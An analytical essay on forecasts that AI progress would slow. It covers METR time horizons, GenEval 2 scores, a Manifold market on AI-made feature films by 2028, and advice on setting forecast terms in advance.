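The doctoral student who predicted in 2022 that AI research would slow down did not name a measure or a date. The forecast failed if we judge it by what the models can do. In METR's revised estimates, the time horizon of the leading models rose from 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Image generators' yearly gains on whole GenEval 2 prompts also grew until 2025. But the student was mainly concerned with new ideas, and nobody can say whether those slowed down because there is no agreed way to count them.

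Gwern looked at the same period and expected the opposite. In a 2022 essay, Gwern predicted that these methods would succeed at video next, though the engineering might take a long time, and called voice synthesis "pretty much solved" apart from problems such as accents and multiple languages. OpenAI announced Sora less than two years later. The claim about voice is right for short sentences but overlooks live conversation, which was still difficult in 2026. Gwern has since said that the most important mistake was a different prediction, that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly.

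The next claims of a slowdown came in November 2024. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) describes reports in Reuters, Bloomberg and The Information that larger language models were bringing smaller returns and that an unreleased OpenAI model had disappointed the company. Gary Marcus said that the field had finally "hit a wall", and Sam Altman replied that there was no wall.

Almost everyone quoted had something at stake. Altman's company needed investors to expect progress. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that gains from bigger models had plateaued, but his new company had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if size stopped mattering. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that GPT-4 had come out 33 months after GPT-3 and was only 19 months old at the time of the reports. With gaps that long between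 improvements, 19 months was too short to show a slowdown.

A month later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl published an analysis that separated the sources of progress. Willison (2024) summarises and quotes it in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, reporting that the three saw attention moving from larger models to inference scaling, which means using more computing power for each answer. They expected this to help most where answers are clearly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming, and much less in writing or translation. They also argued that industry insiders deserve less trust on this question because they have a commercial interest in the answer.

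Later results fit that analysis better than either slogan. GPT-4o, which had topped a popular ranking until the month of the reports, has a time horizon of about 5 minutes on METR's revised tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released a year after the reports, reached 320 minutes. Progress on this measure did not hit a wall, although bigger models alone may still have been bringing smaller returns. METR's tasks are also easy to score, and inference scaling should help most on tasks of that kind.

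Image generation shows a similar split. Having a language model rewrite the prompts helped with lettering and with puzzles that have a definite answer, but not with perspective. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl also distinguish capability from reliability, using the example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. A video generator that produces one usable shot in many attempts is likewise capable but unreliable.

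Forecasts of a general slowdown have a poor record, at least for output. That record is weak evidence about the next forecast, because there have been only a few and they mostly concerned the same companies. Every S-curve eventually flattens, so a slowdown forecast repeated every two years will eventually be right.

### The market on a film made to order

In *Grading my 2018 predictions for 2023* (2023), Scott Alexander gave a 2% chance that by 2028 an AI could make a film to a user's specifications that matched existing big-budget films, and 40% for a short cartoon clip. He then put a similar question to Manifold, a prediction market where people trade mostly with play money and the share price serves as an estimate of the probability.

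The terms of Manifold's market *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full* are a little looser. The film should be roughly comparable to a big-budget studio production, and the system doesn't have to be available to the public. The table gives the market price on the dates I have a record for. The last column is my calculation, explained below.

| Date | Price | Expected from the passing of time | Source |
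|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, before Sora | about 30% | – | *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) |
| February 2024, after Sora | about 40% | – | *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* |
| 23 February 2025 | 40% | 40% | Manifold |
| 3 April 2025 | 37% | 39% | Manifold |
| 24 May 2025 | 38% | 37% | Manifold |
| 18 April 2026 | 26% | 26% | Manifold |
| 10 June 2026 | 32% | 24% | Accrue's *Manifold Creator* |

The drop from 40% to 26% looks like a loss of faith in video generators, and it followed OpenAI's decision to close Sora. Some traders did cite the closure as a reason to bet against the film. But the price of a question with a deadline should fall anyway if nothing happens. In February 2025 there were 1,042 days left until the start of 2028. If the chance of success is the same every day, the price should be

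1 − 0.6^(days left / 1,042)

With 623 days left, this formula gives 26%, which matches the price in April 2026. By June the price was 8 points above the formula's result, so traders had become more optimistic than the time remaining alone would imply. The formula's assumption of a constant daily chance is crude, since better models should make success more likely as the deadline approaches. If traders had expected that from the start, the price should have fallen more slowly, and part of the drop would reflect disappointment.

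The standard of quality matters more than any of these movements. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality* requires only the quality of a famously bad film, and its price was 68% in September 2024. Traders also disagree about what "to a prompt" allows. One suggests that people may connect as many models as they like in advance, as long as each new film then takes only about 20 seconds of human work.

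The feature-length films of 2026 needed far more human work than that. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* describes *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy film by a team of 15 people. The first 25 minutes contain 253 shots, for which the team generated 16,181 clips, or about 64 per shot. ČT24's *První celovečerní AI film v amerických kinech* reports that another film with entirely AI-generated images, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, was to open in selected American cinemas on 4 December 2026. People wrote, directed and edited it, and voiced the characters.

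A hobbyist's experiment came closer to meeting the market's terms. In *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, language models ran the production with a video generator that made clips of 4 to 12 seconds. The footage in the finished film would cost $645 at the generator's price per second, but the total was $5,146 because about seven seconds were discarded for every second used. In 2024, *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* described a similar hypothetical procedure, with a language model writing an outline and Sora filling it in one minute at a time, and said it needed only incremental improvement. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but the clips in this experiment were still much shorter than a minute.

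### Fixing the terms in advance

People who disagree about a plateau can avoid most of these problems by settling four things before they see the results.

1. **The measure.** They should name the test, the people who will mark it and the models that qualify, such as the best public model of each year. They should also run the older models again whenever the test changes. METR did this for 14 language models, which is how readers can tell that its new tasks changed the trend.

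2. **The scale.** On whole GenEval 2 prompts, the best scores in Kamath and colleagues' comparison were 2.5%, 4.3%, 14.3% and 31.0% for models from 2022 to 2025. The yearly gain in points kept growing. But the odds of a correct picture (correct ones divided by incorrect ones) rose 1.8-fold, then 3.7-fold, then 2.7-fold, so on that scale progress slowed in the last year. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same factor every year, which makes them a sensible choice for a score that can't pass 100%.

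3. **The window.** Both ends need a date, whether or not a company is about to release a new model. Zhu moved the end of the window after seeing the August 2026 prices. There was a good reason, and Zhu disclosed the change and published both results, but without that disclosure nobody could have told a correction from a convenient choice.

4. **The refuting result.** Between 2023 and 2025, the odds on whole GenEval 2 prompts rose tenfold. Someone who believes that progress is slowing could predict that they will rise less than fivefold between 2025 and 2027, which would leave the best score below 69%. Another tenfold rise would take it to 82% and refute the claim. The two sides would also have to agree that a score between 69% and 82% leaves the question open.
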